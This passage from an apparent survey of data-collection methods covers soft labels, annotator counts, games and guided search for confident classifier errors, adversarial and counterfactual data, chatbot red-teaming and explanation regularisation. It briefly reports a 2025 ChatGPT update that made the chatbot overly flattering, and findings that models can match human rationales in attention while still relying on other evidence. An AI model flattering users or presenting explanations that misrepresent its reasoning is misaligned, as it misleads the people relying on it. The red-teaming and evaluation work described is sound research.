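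They warn that results on digits and small networks may not carry over to medical images or language. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) provide a similar control for photographs in *Same Target, Different Basins*. They trained networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10H photographs, using either the majority of the human votes or the full soft labels. Accuracy was 85.7% with the majority and 86.9% with soft labels. The gain of about one point, with both networks using the same votes, is about as large as the variation between runs. The test photographs came from the same collection, and none of these later studies repeated the 2019 comparison on distant photographs, so it is still unclear how much of the two-point gain in that comparison came from corrected labels.

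In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy changed significantly on only one of three data sets, rising from 51.8% to 55.3% when their models judged pairs of sentences. KL divergence fell on all three. They report an average fall of 32%, but their results show falls of 32% for disputed photographs, 13% for pairs of sentences and 16% for politeness, which average about 20%.

### Label smoothing as a control

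Developers can also produce soft targets without collecting any extra judgements. Label smoothing takes a share α of the probability away from the majority answer and spreads it evenly over all K answers:

target(c) = (1 − α) · [1 if c is the majority answer, otherwise 0] + α / K

With three answers and α = 0.3, every target is 0.80 for the majority answer and 0.10 for each of the others. An item whose answers split 62/25/13 gets the same target as one on which everyone agreed. If a model trained on these targets did as well as one trained on human splits, collecting the extra judgements would waste money.

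In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested this on ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 judgements each. Kohli trained a language model with 86 million parameters on hard labels, on five strengths of smoothing, and on the full soft labels. The correlation between the model's uncertainty about an item and people's disagreement about it was 0.643 with soft labels, 0.487 with hard labels, and between 0.446 and 0.489 with smoothing. Smoothing therefore did not help the model tell disputed items from clear ones. When Kohli trained on labels from 80 judges and tested against the other 20, the correlation was still highest with soft labels, at 0.577, compared with 0.425 with hard labels and at most 0.417 with smoothing.

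Smoothing did better at matching the split on average. KL divergence was 0.226 with hard labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with soft labels, so smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement from soft labels without extra annotation. Very strong smoothing (α = 0.5) beat soft labels on the most disputed third of the items, but it more than doubled the divergence on the clearest third.

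Accuracy was 77.8% with soft labels and 76.9% with hard ones, but the difference was not significant. A developer who only needs the top answer may do better with other free methods. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's comparison, the most accurate network, at 88.2%, was trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. But it was poorly calibrated. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with 7.0 for majority labels and 1.9 for soft labels.

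In Kohli's results, by contrast, soft labels gave worse calibration on the same measure, with an average gap of 9.8 points compared with 3.6 for hard labels. The measure counts a prediction as right if it matches the majority label. If a model gives that label 62% confidence on items where 62% of people chose it, the model is right every time, so the measure treats it as underconfident. This happens often with sentence pairs that divide people and rarely with photographs that most people recognise. Before measuring calibration, a developer has to decide whether 62% should mean the chance of matching the majority or the share of people who would choose that label.

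A model whose probabilities closely match human splits can still make bad decisions. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes this objection to measures that compare the two. Knowing that 40% of people object to a post does not settle whether a content filter should block or allow it, because that depends on the harm from each kind of mistake.

### How many judges per item

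Kohli also retrained the model on labels from random subsets of the judges. Moving from hard labels to soft labels from all the judges improved the model, and the table shows what share of that improvement each number of judges achieved. The second pair of columns comes from repeating the experiment on 990 chatbot conversations from the DICES project, where the full panel had 58 judges.

| Judges per item | Sentences: matching the split | Sentences: ranking by disagreement | Conversations: matching the split | Conversations: ranking by disagreement |
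|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About 10 judges were enough for the model's probabilities to match the split, but it took 20 to 50 for its uncertainty to identify the disputed items. Matching the split depends mainly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few judges can estimate fairly well. Identifying disputed items also depends on the rarer answers. In the 62/25/13 example, three judges would miss the third answer about 66% of the time, ten judges 25%, and twenty judges 6%.

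The right number of judges therefore depends on how the labels will be used. For a classifier that only needs to give the most popular answer on mostly clear items, a soft label adds little and a small panel with a majority vote may be enough. If the model's output should show how people would split, ten judges are a reasonable starting point. If the model's uncertainty will be used to choose which cases a person sees, twenty or more may be worthwhile. Kohli expects the difference between the measures to hold elsewhere, but not the exact numbers, which come from a task with three answers and models much smaller than today's chatbots. A developer can find the numbers for a new task by having 50 people judge a small pilot set and repeating the calculation on random subsets of those people.

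Developers can also vary the number of judgements by item. Peterson and colleagues suggest concentrating on the minority of images that people dispute. For example, developers could collect five judgements on every item and continue to twenty where the five disagree. If 30% of the items need the extra judgements, the average is 9.5 per item. This would miss some disputed items. If people split 62/25/13 on an item, five judges would still all give the same answer about 9% of the time. With three judges in the first round, this would rise to 26%. None of these experiments tested such a scheme.

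Kohli kept the items fixed, so the results cannot show whether a budget is better spent on more judges or on more items. The experiments also used all 100 judgements per item on a separate set of items to select models, and a developer with only ten per item would not have that data.

When judgements are few, a small correction to the counts helps. Kohli added a third of a vote to each of the three answers before calculating their shares. Ten votes that split 7/3/0 then become 0.67/0.30/0.03, and the model no longer learns that the third answer is impossible. With this correction, ten judges gave almost the same KL divergence as a hundred (0.137 against 0.136). The Dawid-Skene method would prepare such labels poorly because its estimates remove most of the disagreement.

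### Getting more from each judgement

Another option is to draw one vote per item at random for each pass through the data and train on it as a hard label. The 62/25/13 item then appears with its first answer in about 62% of passes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that the expected loss is the same as with the soft label, so only the path of training differs. With five votes per photograph, the test loss was 0.560 with this method and 0.586 with soft labels. Three versions of the method did better than soft labels at every number of votes tested, from 5 to 50, but none of the differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The method needs no extra data if the developer has kept the individual votes or their shares.

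The same experiment produced a small result on interpretability. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used Grad-CAM, an attribution method that shades the parts of an image that influenced the output, and compared the shading across repeated training runs. The correlation between runs was 0.90 with sampled votes and 0.80 with soft labels. Stable shading is easier to work with, but it may still misrepresent what influenced the output, and the comparison left out majority labels. Otherwise, soft labels do little for interpretability. A user who sees an output of 0.62/0.25/0.13 can tell that people would probably disagree, but not what they would disagree about.

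Judges can also report their own uncertainty. If everyone is 51% sure that a picture shows a frog and 49% sure that it shows a bird, everyone will answer "frog", and the votes will be unanimous. Collins and colleagues asked 248 people on Prolific for the most likely category and its probability, an optional second category and its probability, and any categories they could rule out. Labels from about six people per photograph trained networks roughly as well as CIFAR-10H labels from 51 people.

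The method took more time in total than collecting single clicks. Each answer took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a click, so six people using the method spent 192 seconds on a photograph, while 51 people clicking once spent about 92. The method makes most sense when judges are scarce, as with medical specialists. A simpler version, in which people would pick only the two most likely categories, would take six people an estimated 77 seconds, and it did nearly as well as the full version in a simulation.

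Pavlovic and colleagues avoided numerical probabilities because people are often bad at estimating them. Their "unsure" option is easier to use, but the developer has to decide how much weight to give it. They got similar results when they gave "unsure" the same weight as "yes" and when they gave it half. Asking about each answer separately may matter more, since people who see one long list tend to pick the first plausible option and consider the rest less carefully.

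## Finding and collecting the cases a model gets wrong

Soft labels improve what a model learns from inputs a developer has already collected. A model can also fail on kinds of input nobody thought to collect, and it may give wrong answers to them with high confidence. Researchers call these confident errors "unknown unknowns". People can look for them and developers can train on what they find, but this does not always prevent new failures.

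### Why confidence does not reveal confident errors

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs. All the dogs in its training photographs are black, and all the cats are white or brown, so the model can separate them by colour alone and ignore noses and whiskers. If it does, it will call a white dog a cat with high confidence, because the photograph clearly fits the rule it learned. Its confidence therefore gives no warning that the training data left out white dogs.

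Developers usually ask people to check the outputs a model is least sure of, so they can miss mistakes the model makes confidently. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a photograph that a person checks only if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat. Active learning, which chooses new examples for people to label, often misses confident mistakes too because it favours inputs the model is unsure about.

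Better calibration does not identify which outputs are wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 98% confidence to each of 500 outputs, about 10 will be wrong, but all 500 have the same score, so someone has to review all of them to find the errors.

That much reviewing may be acceptable for estimating the error rate, but it is a poor way to learn what kinds of error the model makes. If one kind accounts for a tenth of the errors, reviewing 500 cases will yield one example of it on average, with a 37% chance of yielding none.

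Random checking is even less efficient when the important cases are rare. In an example from Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost's *Beat the Machine* (2011), one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a classifier correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. It therefore misses one hateful page in every 20,000 pages. A person checking at random would have to read about that many to find it, or about 19,000 if they read only the pages the classifier labelled harmless.

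### Games that pay people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people to find pages that the classifier got wrong. Mechanical Turk workers earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier misclassified. Trusted reviewers decided the right answers.

The game needed several revisions. At first, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers started showing them the classifier's output immediately. Workers then concentrated on harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly blocked, which were easier to find than missed hate speech. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier's correct answers were wrong. The final version had a separate task for each type of mistake, and the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

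In this version, 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample. For adult content, more than 25% of submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 16% of the sample. The random sample took equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence, which finds more errors than ordinary random sampling, but mostly ones where the classifier had low confidence. In a quarter of the errors from the game, the classifier had passed an offensive page with 100% confidence.

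These percentages exaggerate the game's advantage. Workers saw the classifier's output before they submitted a page, so they could drop pages it got right. The 27% leaves out the dropped pages and the time spent looking at them. A developer comparing the two methods would need the cost per confident error, including unsuccessful searches.

Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the errors had anything in common. They trained a new model to separate missed offensive pages from wrongly blocked harmless ones, using only pages from the game. It did well on other pages from the game, so the errors shared some patterns. But it did badly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those errors did badly on the ones from the game. The two methods therefore found different weaknesses, and a developer who has the resources for both has reason to use both.

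Later projects changed what players had to do. In *Contradict the Machine*, by Vandenhof and Law, workers saw simple rules that approximated how a model made its confident predictions, and had to think of cases that contradicted the rules. A 2020 public challenge, described in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, rewarded people for finding photographs in an existing collection that image classifiers got wrong.

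### Guided search over groups of inputs

In a game, people have to think of the failures themselves. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search in which an algorithm chooses the inputs and a person only labels them. It works on a pool of unlabelled inputs and needs no access to the model's training data or internal workings.

1. Choose an answer for which mistakes are costly, and collect the inputs to which the model gave this answer with confidence above a threshold.
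2. Divide these inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence. Each group gets a short description, such as a set of image features its members share.
3. Ask a person to label one randomly chosen input from each group.
4. Give each group a score based on the errors found there so far and on how few of its inputs the person has checked.
5. Ask for the label of another input from the group with the highest score, update the scores, and repeat until the budget runs out.

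The score balances returning to groups that have already produced errors against trying neglected ones. Leaving out an adjustment for groups that shrink as people check them, it is:

score(g) = r(g) + √(2 ln N / n(g))

Here r(g) is the average reward from group g, n(g) is the number of checks in that group, and N is the total across all groups. The reward is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise, minus a small labelling cost. Suppose 20 checks in one group found 10 confident errors, and 4 checks in another found 1. Ignoring labelling costs, the first group scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06 and the second scores 0.25 + 1.26 = 1.51. The algorithm chooses the second group next because four checks are too few to rule it out.

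Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on a model trained only on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The algorithm repeatedly checked groups of white and brown dogs and made fewer checks among white cats, which the training data had covered. With a budget of 20% of the pool, it had lower "regret", the difference in total reward from an ideal search, than random checking, checking the least confident outputs, or checking the inputs least like the training data. Because the results are reported as regret, they do not show how many errors the search found per hundred checks.

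The search assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. In three of the four data sets, the researchers had created the errors by removing whole groups from the training data, which makes errors more likely to cluster. In the fourth, which was more natural, they trained models on reviews of electronics and tested them on reviews of books. The complete search still did best there, but a standard rule for choosing between groups did slightly better than the researchers' own rule. They also set the confidence threshold at 0.65, which is low when there are only two possible answers. Unlike a game, the search can only find errors that are already in the pool.

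### Written failure reports

People can also describe in words what went wrong. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, trained a model that was over 99% accurate at detecting whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses. They showed Mechanical Turk workers photographs it had got wrong, three at a time, and asked the workers why they thought the model had failed. They paid $1 for about five minutes' work and collected 163 reports. For a second model, which wrote captions, they asked how the caption was wrong, because the type of mistake in a caption is not obvious.

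Ten people with machine-learning experience then looked for patterns in the reports on glasses, using a tool that placed similar phrases near each other. Seven suspected that the model made mistakes on glasses with thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark lenses, and four suspected covered eyes.

Developers have to check such suspicions for two reasons. First, the reports cover only failures, so they do not show how often the model succeeds on similar photographs. If 40% of people with glasses wear thin frames, about 40% of the failures will involve thin frames even if frame thickness makes no difference. Second, a worker's explanation may be plausible but not faithful. For example, a worker may blame clear frames when the model failed because the glasses sat low on the face.

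The tool supported a check for each problem. Developers could search for new photographs that fitted the description and measure the model's accuracy on them. They could also edit a photograph, for instance by darkening the frames, and see whether the output changed. Editing can support a causal explanation because the rest of the photograph stays the same.

Cabrera and colleagues then retrained the model with 673 extra photographs of the suspected weaknesses, including clear frames and covered faces. At almost every training set size, it outperformed a model given 644 other photographs from the web. The advantage shrank as the original training set grew to tens of thousands of photographs. They measured performance on the original test set, so the result shows better general performance but not how many of the weaknesses disappeared.

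Workers in this experiment explained errors the researchers already knew about. Users of a released product would have to notice the errors first, which is only realistic when they can understand the input and see the output. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues asked people for a more structured description, based on the concepts a model should know and those it does know.

### From known errors to new training examples

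The simplest use of a confident error is to correct its label and train on it. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) compares this with a method intended to address errors nobody has found yet. Participants saw a text that a classifier had misclassified and wrote a possible reason for the error. Others suggested a different reason that might cause further errors. People then wrote new examples to fit these reasons, and the researchers added them to the training data. In a parallel version, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote both the reasons and the examples.

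The researchers tested two classifiers on three tasks, using two programs that alter words or letters to provoke errors. Relabelling known errors reduced confident errors by 11% for one classifier and 7% for the other. The average reduction was 15.8% with examples written by people and 22.4% with examples from GPT-3.5. Accuracy on unaltered texts changed little.

These averages give more weight to the task with the most errors, where people did worst. If each of the twelve comparisons counts equally, the reductions are about 22% for people and 23% for GPT-3.5. People did much better on the task of judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, where one comparison showed a 56% reduction. In one comparison on a task that several participants misunderstood, people's examples increased confident errors by 5%. People's examples cost $1,072 in total and GPT-3.5's cost $46.

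The test used errors from the same altering programs for training and testing, so the results do not show protection against other kinds of failure. A fall in confident errors also does not show that a model gets more answers right, because it may only have become less confident. Lippmann and colleagues did find lower confidence in the remaining errors, which is useful if someone checks uncertain outputs.

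### Writing examples until the model fails

In adversarial data collection, people write new inputs for a model, see its responses, and keep trying until it gives a wrong answer. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text follows from another. They gave each writer a passage and a target answer, such as "definitely incorrect". The writer wrote a statement for which that answer was correct, then saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.

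Two other people checked each statement that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. This step is essential because a writer can easily seem to fool a model by giving a statement the wrong label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again.

The work became harder after the first round. The share of examples that were verified errors fell from 18% in the first round to 8% in the second, and was 9% in the third, which included new kinds of text. The average time per verified example rose from 199 seconds to 355, then fell to 284. A falling error rate suggests that the model has improved, but writers might also have run out of ideas or effort.

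Adding the new data to the training set raised one model's accuracy on the adversarial test sets from 32.8% to 53.7%, while its accuracy on an ordinary test set stayed at about 93%. The gains were uneven on separate tests of particular skills. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning, which writers had often used to fool the model, and by about four points on antonyms. It hardly changed on negation or on misleading word overlap between the two texts, although Nie and colleagues list both among the skills that the data helped with.

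Platforms later made such collection easier to repeat. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a website where people try to fool current models on inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. In a new round of the inference task, writers faced two types of model so that the data would depend less on the weaknesses of one. For sentiment, writers who edited an existing review produced more varied sentences than those who started from scratch.

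### A randomised comparison

These studies did not show whether the same effort would have been better spent on ordinary examples. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, a study with 984 workers, of whom 741 wrote questions. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool the language model BERT, another tried to fool a second model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model.

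All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles. They wrote five questions per passage, marked the answers in the text, and received base pay of $0.75. Writers in the adversarial groups also earned $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all the work of any writer who failed at least 20% of these checks. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

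The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For each passage where someone had fooled BERT, they took the questions that fooled it, an equal number of random questions from the writers who were trying to fool it, and an equal number from the third group. They did the same for ELECTRA. The random questions let them separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the successful questions.

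The table shows results for RoBERTa, a third model, after training on about 11,300 questions of each type. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial set, against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Earlier adversarial set, against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
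| Earlier adversarial set, against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| News questions (NewsQA) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| Questions needing calculation (DROP) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |

On the three adversarial sets, which other researchers had collected earlier, Kaushik and colleagues report that training on questions that fooled BERT gave scores 6.2 to 9.3 points higher than training on ordinary questions, although their own results show one difference of 10.2 points. On 12 other data sets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. RoBERTa scored higher with ordinary questions on 11 of the 12. The exception was DROP, which had also been collected adversarially. BERT scored significantly higher with ordinary questions on nine of the 12 sets, and by more than 10 points on six of those.

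In most comparisons, the random questions made better training data than only the questions that had fooled the model. In the sets collected with BERT, writers also asked less often about dates and people, which BERT probably handled well. More of their questions needed numerical reasoning (11 in a sample of 100 that fooled BERT and 18 in 100 random ones, compared with 7 in 100 ordinary ones). Training on such questions gives a model more examples of a few difficult types and fewer of everything else.

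Mixing the new questions with 23,100 existing ones narrowed the gap on some data sets but did not reverse the overall result. The comparison is limited because adversarial writers could double their pay through bonuses, so the groups differed in their incentives as well as in whether they faced a model. The study also covered only one round of collection, in which neither target model improved.

### What more rounds add

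Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of data collection, using only ten passages to keep it affordable. Workers wrote statements about the passages with no model, against a fixed model, or against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each method produced 11,000 statements before checking. The main test used about 1,000 statements that researchers wrote about the same passages without a model.

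Ordinary collection worked best for the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third method made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but the researchers found that a few adversarial examples were still better value than many ordinary ones. The adversarial examples were also more varied and contained fewer accidental clues to the right answer.

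The benefit partly carried over to a different model. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, which no writer had tried to fool, on the same three datasets. Its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data and 85.8% with data written to fool the retrained model, a 16% reduction in errors.

On tests that did not use the ten passages, however, all three methods left the model about as accurate as it was before this training. The extra rounds had covered the possible questions about those passages more thoroughly but had not made the model better at the task in general. So the result does not contradict the randomised study. Repeated adversarial collection can help where the inputs resemble those that people attacked, but neither experiment found the broader robustness to new sources that researchers had hoped for.

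### Changing a text just enough to change its label

Counterfactual editing is meant to remove accidental patterns from training data. An editor starts with a labelled text and makes the smallest change that gives it a different label. For example, "a horror film with a gripping plot" might become "a horror film with a tedious plot". If most reviews of horror films in the training data are negative, a model may learn to predict a negative label from the word "horror". Training on both versions should make this less likely, because "horror" appears once with each label and the two versions differ only in the word that changes the label.

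In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this with pairs of sentences. Editors rewrote either the first or the second sentence to change the relation between them. The table shows a model's accuracy after training on different data.

| Training data | Original pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
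| 1,670 original pairs and 6,600 edited versions | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

With the same amount of data, editing raised accuracy on edited pairs by nearly 12 points and lowered it on original pairs by about four. Training on the mixed set also gave slightly higher accuracy on edited pairs than training on 60 times as many original pairs. But the edited test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so the model may have learned how editors usually change a sentence. The gain therefore does not establish that the model will do better on text from new sources.

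The smallest possible edits are also repetitive. An editor who always replaces an adjective teaches the model about adjectives, but not about sarcasm, reported opinions or the other ways a review can turn negative. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, criticise such edits as too simple. They used a language model to make looser changes that kept some resemblance to the original review. Training on the resulting reviews improved sentiment classification on both the original kind of text and text from other sources, and in some settings worked better than training on edits by people. This supports using contrasting examples, but not the rule that changes should be as small as possible.

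Editing could also reduce the shift in subject matter that the randomised study found. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving adversarial writers an existing question to change, so that the collection stays closer to the questions people normally ask.

### Red-teaming chatbots

In human red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. An early version for conversation was *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019). People tried to get offensive messages past a classifier over three rounds, and the researchers retrained it after each one. For comparison, the researchers also collected 3,000 messages without a classifier. The adversarial messages contained fewer words from a list of offensive terms, and spotting them required a better understanding of language.

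Chatbots are harder to test than classifiers because their prompts have no single right answer. Nie and colleagues noted that it was less clear how to apply their method to systems that generate text. Someone has to judge each reply, and safety experts and crowd workers can reach different verdicts, as they did in the DICES project. A red team's success rate therefore means little without the grading instructions and information about the graders.

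Different people are likely to find different failures. For hate speech, Kiela and colleagues hired and trained analysts because they considered the subject too complex for crowd workers. They also expected that, as models improved, researchers would increasingly need linguists to find errors. Specialists, though, can only test situations that they or their employer think of. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. The company recognised the problem only after many users complained on social media, partly because it is hard to foresee all the ways people will use a chatbot.

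People tend to complain publicly about problems that are obvious or amusing enough to share. Users in a structured audit can look for less visible ones. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 users spent three weeks examining Stable Diffusion, a system that makes images from text, for bias and other harms. The WeAudit tool helped them investigate outputs, discuss them with others and write reports. Ten industry practitioners working on generative AI then assessed the approach. The study did not measure whether the reports led to lasting repairs.

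Developers also need a way to receive reports and act on them. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, people commonly either email the developer privately, and may hear nothing more, or criticise the company on social media. Neither route ensures that the flaw gets fixed. The paper proposes standard reports and a centre that coordinates disclosure, following the example of software security. Standard reports would also be easier to combine, and many similar reports suggest a fault in the system rather than an isolated bad conversation.

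Retesting a model on the reported conversations it was trained on shows only whether it now handles those conversations. To find out whether the fix works more widely, the developer should have red-teamers who have not seen a description of the fix look for the same kind of failure in their own ways. The developer should also test harmless requests on similar subjects, since a chatbot that refuses everything would pass if it were tested only on harmful ones.

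### A test for real gain

Retesting on old failures is misleading even when a model has not memorised them. A model scores zero on a collection of its own errors, so almost any change will look like an improvement. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, the model that writers had tried to fool scored 0% on the resulting test set. RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data and none of the adversarial examples, scored 47.6%. Without that comparison, a developer could have credited the adversarial data with a gain that came from changing models.

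A fairer test uses failures that different people found against a different model:

1. Before collection starts, divide the people into two groups. Use the first group's failures for training and the second group's only for testing.
2. Have the second group work against a model from another family, so that the test set does not start with a score of zero for the model under repair.
3. Spend the same amount of money on ordinary examples, and use them to train a comparison model from the same starting point.
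4. Compare the two trained models on the second group's failures, and on ordinary inputs from sources that neither training set used.

If two models are each right about half the time on 400 test cases, their scores need to differ by up to seven percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A developer who expects a smaller gain needs more cases.

Published experiments already include parts of this test. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for testing. The adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 21 points on examples from all writers and by 16 points on examples from the reserved writers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore remained with new writers, although they faced the same type of model. The randomised study changed both the writers and the type of model. RoBERTa, trained on questions that fooled BERT, improved on sets that other people had collected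 against three different models.

But RoBERTa trained on adversarial questions did worse on most of the ordinary data sets. A developer who expects users to keep trying to defeat a model might accept that loss. If the inputs will instead come from a new source, such as another newspaper or medical journal, the study suggests spending the money on ordinary examples.

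## Telling a model which evidence to use

A label gives the right answer but not the part of the input that supports it. New examples in which an accidental pattern fails can make a model less likely to use that pattern, but only indirectly. People can instead mark the words or image regions that justify a label, and developers can train the model to rely on them. This method, called explanation regularisation, is meant to improve both robustness and interpretability, but in practice it can change a model's explanations without changing the evidence the model uses to reach its answers.

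### A penalty for the wrong evidence

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = L(label) + λ · L(explanation)

Training uses two losses. The first is the ordinary classification loss, and the second measures how far the model's attributions differ from the rationale a person marked in the text. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the second loss. The model needs rationales only during training.

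Suppose a person labels "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive and marks "acting" and "superb" as the evidence. The attribution method here is attention, whose weights add up to 1 across the words, so each marked word gets a target weight of 0.50.

| | The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's attention | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
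| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The differences add up to 1.20, an average of 0.15 per word. If the classification loss is 0.20 and λ is 1, the total loss is 0.35. Training can reduce the total loss to 0.20 by moving the attention to the two marked words, even if the classification does not improve.

### Better explanations from the same computation

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether the penalty changes which words a model relies on. They trained a language model to classify short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. People had rated the sentiment of individual phrases, and a rule used those ratings to mark words as rationales. They trained each version of the model 15 times and also tested it on longer reviews from other sources.

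Guiding the attention in the model's top layer raised the average score on one set of film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1. Scores on Yelp, IMDB and Amazon reviews rose by between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and the score on the original source did not change. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs doing very badly on unfamiliar text. Scores on the first set of film reviews varied so much between runs that chance could explain the gain of 2.1 points, but the gain of 0.7 points on Yelp was more consistent.

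The researchers measured agreement with the rationales by calculating how often a marked word received a higher attribution than an unmarked one. Random attributions would score 50. The score for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. They also applied five attribution methods that training had not used. The score changed by 0.3 points or less for four of them and rose from 59.0 to 64.5 for the fifth. When they compared the layers, they found that agreement had improved only in the top one.

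The top layer can give all its attention to "superb" and still use the unmarked words. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every word by mixing in information from other words, so by the top layer, the numbers for "superb" may already include information from "plot" and "drags".

The model can therefore satisfy the penalty while computing its answer much as before. Its attention map looks more like human reasoning but has become a less faithful guide to how the model reasons. This conclusion assumes that the other attribution methods are roughly right about what the model uses. Any of them could be wrong, but nearly all of them showed no change, which is hard to reconcile with a large shift in the evidence the model uses.

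### The cost of forcing real reliance

Ferreira and colleagues also guided attention rollout, which combines the attention from all layers, so it is harder for a model to satisfy the guidance by changing only one layer. With the ordinary combined loss, rollout's agreement with the marked words rose by less than one point, but the score on film reviews rose to 92.7. The model apparently did better on unfamiliar text without relying more on the marked words.

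They then required close agreement with the rationales:

minimise L(label), subject to L(explanation) ≤ b

They set the limit b near the lowest explanation loss they could reach by training on that loss alone. The table includes DecompX, an attribution method that tracks each word's contribution through the whole model. They did not use it in training.

| Training | Score on film reviews | Score on Yelp | Agreement: top-layer attention | Agreement: rollout | Agreement: DecompX |
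|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.0 | 94.4 | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 |
| Attention, combined loss | 93.1 | 95.1 | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, combined loss | 92.7 | 94.8 | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 |
| Attention, strict limit | 90.6 | 94.5 | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, strict limit | 89.6 | 92.4 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 |

Only the strict limit on rollout clearly changed what DecompX showed, and it lowered the scores on every test set. A strict limit on another whole-model method had the same kind of effect and reduced the film-review score to 75.8, with very large differences between runs. The scores may have fallen because rationales omit useful context. For example, a person who marks "superb" assumes the reader will also notice a "not" in front of it.

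Agreement with the rationales also did not predict which training runs would do best on unfamiliar text. A developer therefore cannot find the most robust model by picking the one whose explanations look most human. The experiments covered one type of model and one task, so the size of the trade-off may differ for other models and tasks.

A developer who uses explanation regularisation should check the result with attribution methods that were not used in training, including at least one that covers all layers. The developer must also compare the result with a model trained without rationales, because a DecompX score of 58 shows no improvement if the unguided model also scores 58. Another check is to delete the marked words and see whether the output changes more than it did before the guidance.

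### Studies that report gains

Ferreira and colleagues accept that explanation regularisation can help on unfamiliar data, but they dispute the usual reason given, that the model relies more on the evidence people marked. Some earlier work already showed signs of a problem. *ER-Test* (2022), which they cite among the studies reporting such gains, mentions a finding that closer agreement with human rationales does not always improve performance. In *REFER* (2023), researchers trained models with rationales for 0.1% to 100% of the examples. Using half the rationales produced about as much agreement with people as using all of them, while task performance fell as the number of rationales rose.

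*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that human judges preferred the explanations of a model whose attention had been trained on human rationales to those of a model with ordinary attention. This shows that the explanations became more plausible, but not that they better reflected how the model made its predictions, because a model that had changed only its attention map could have received the same ratings.

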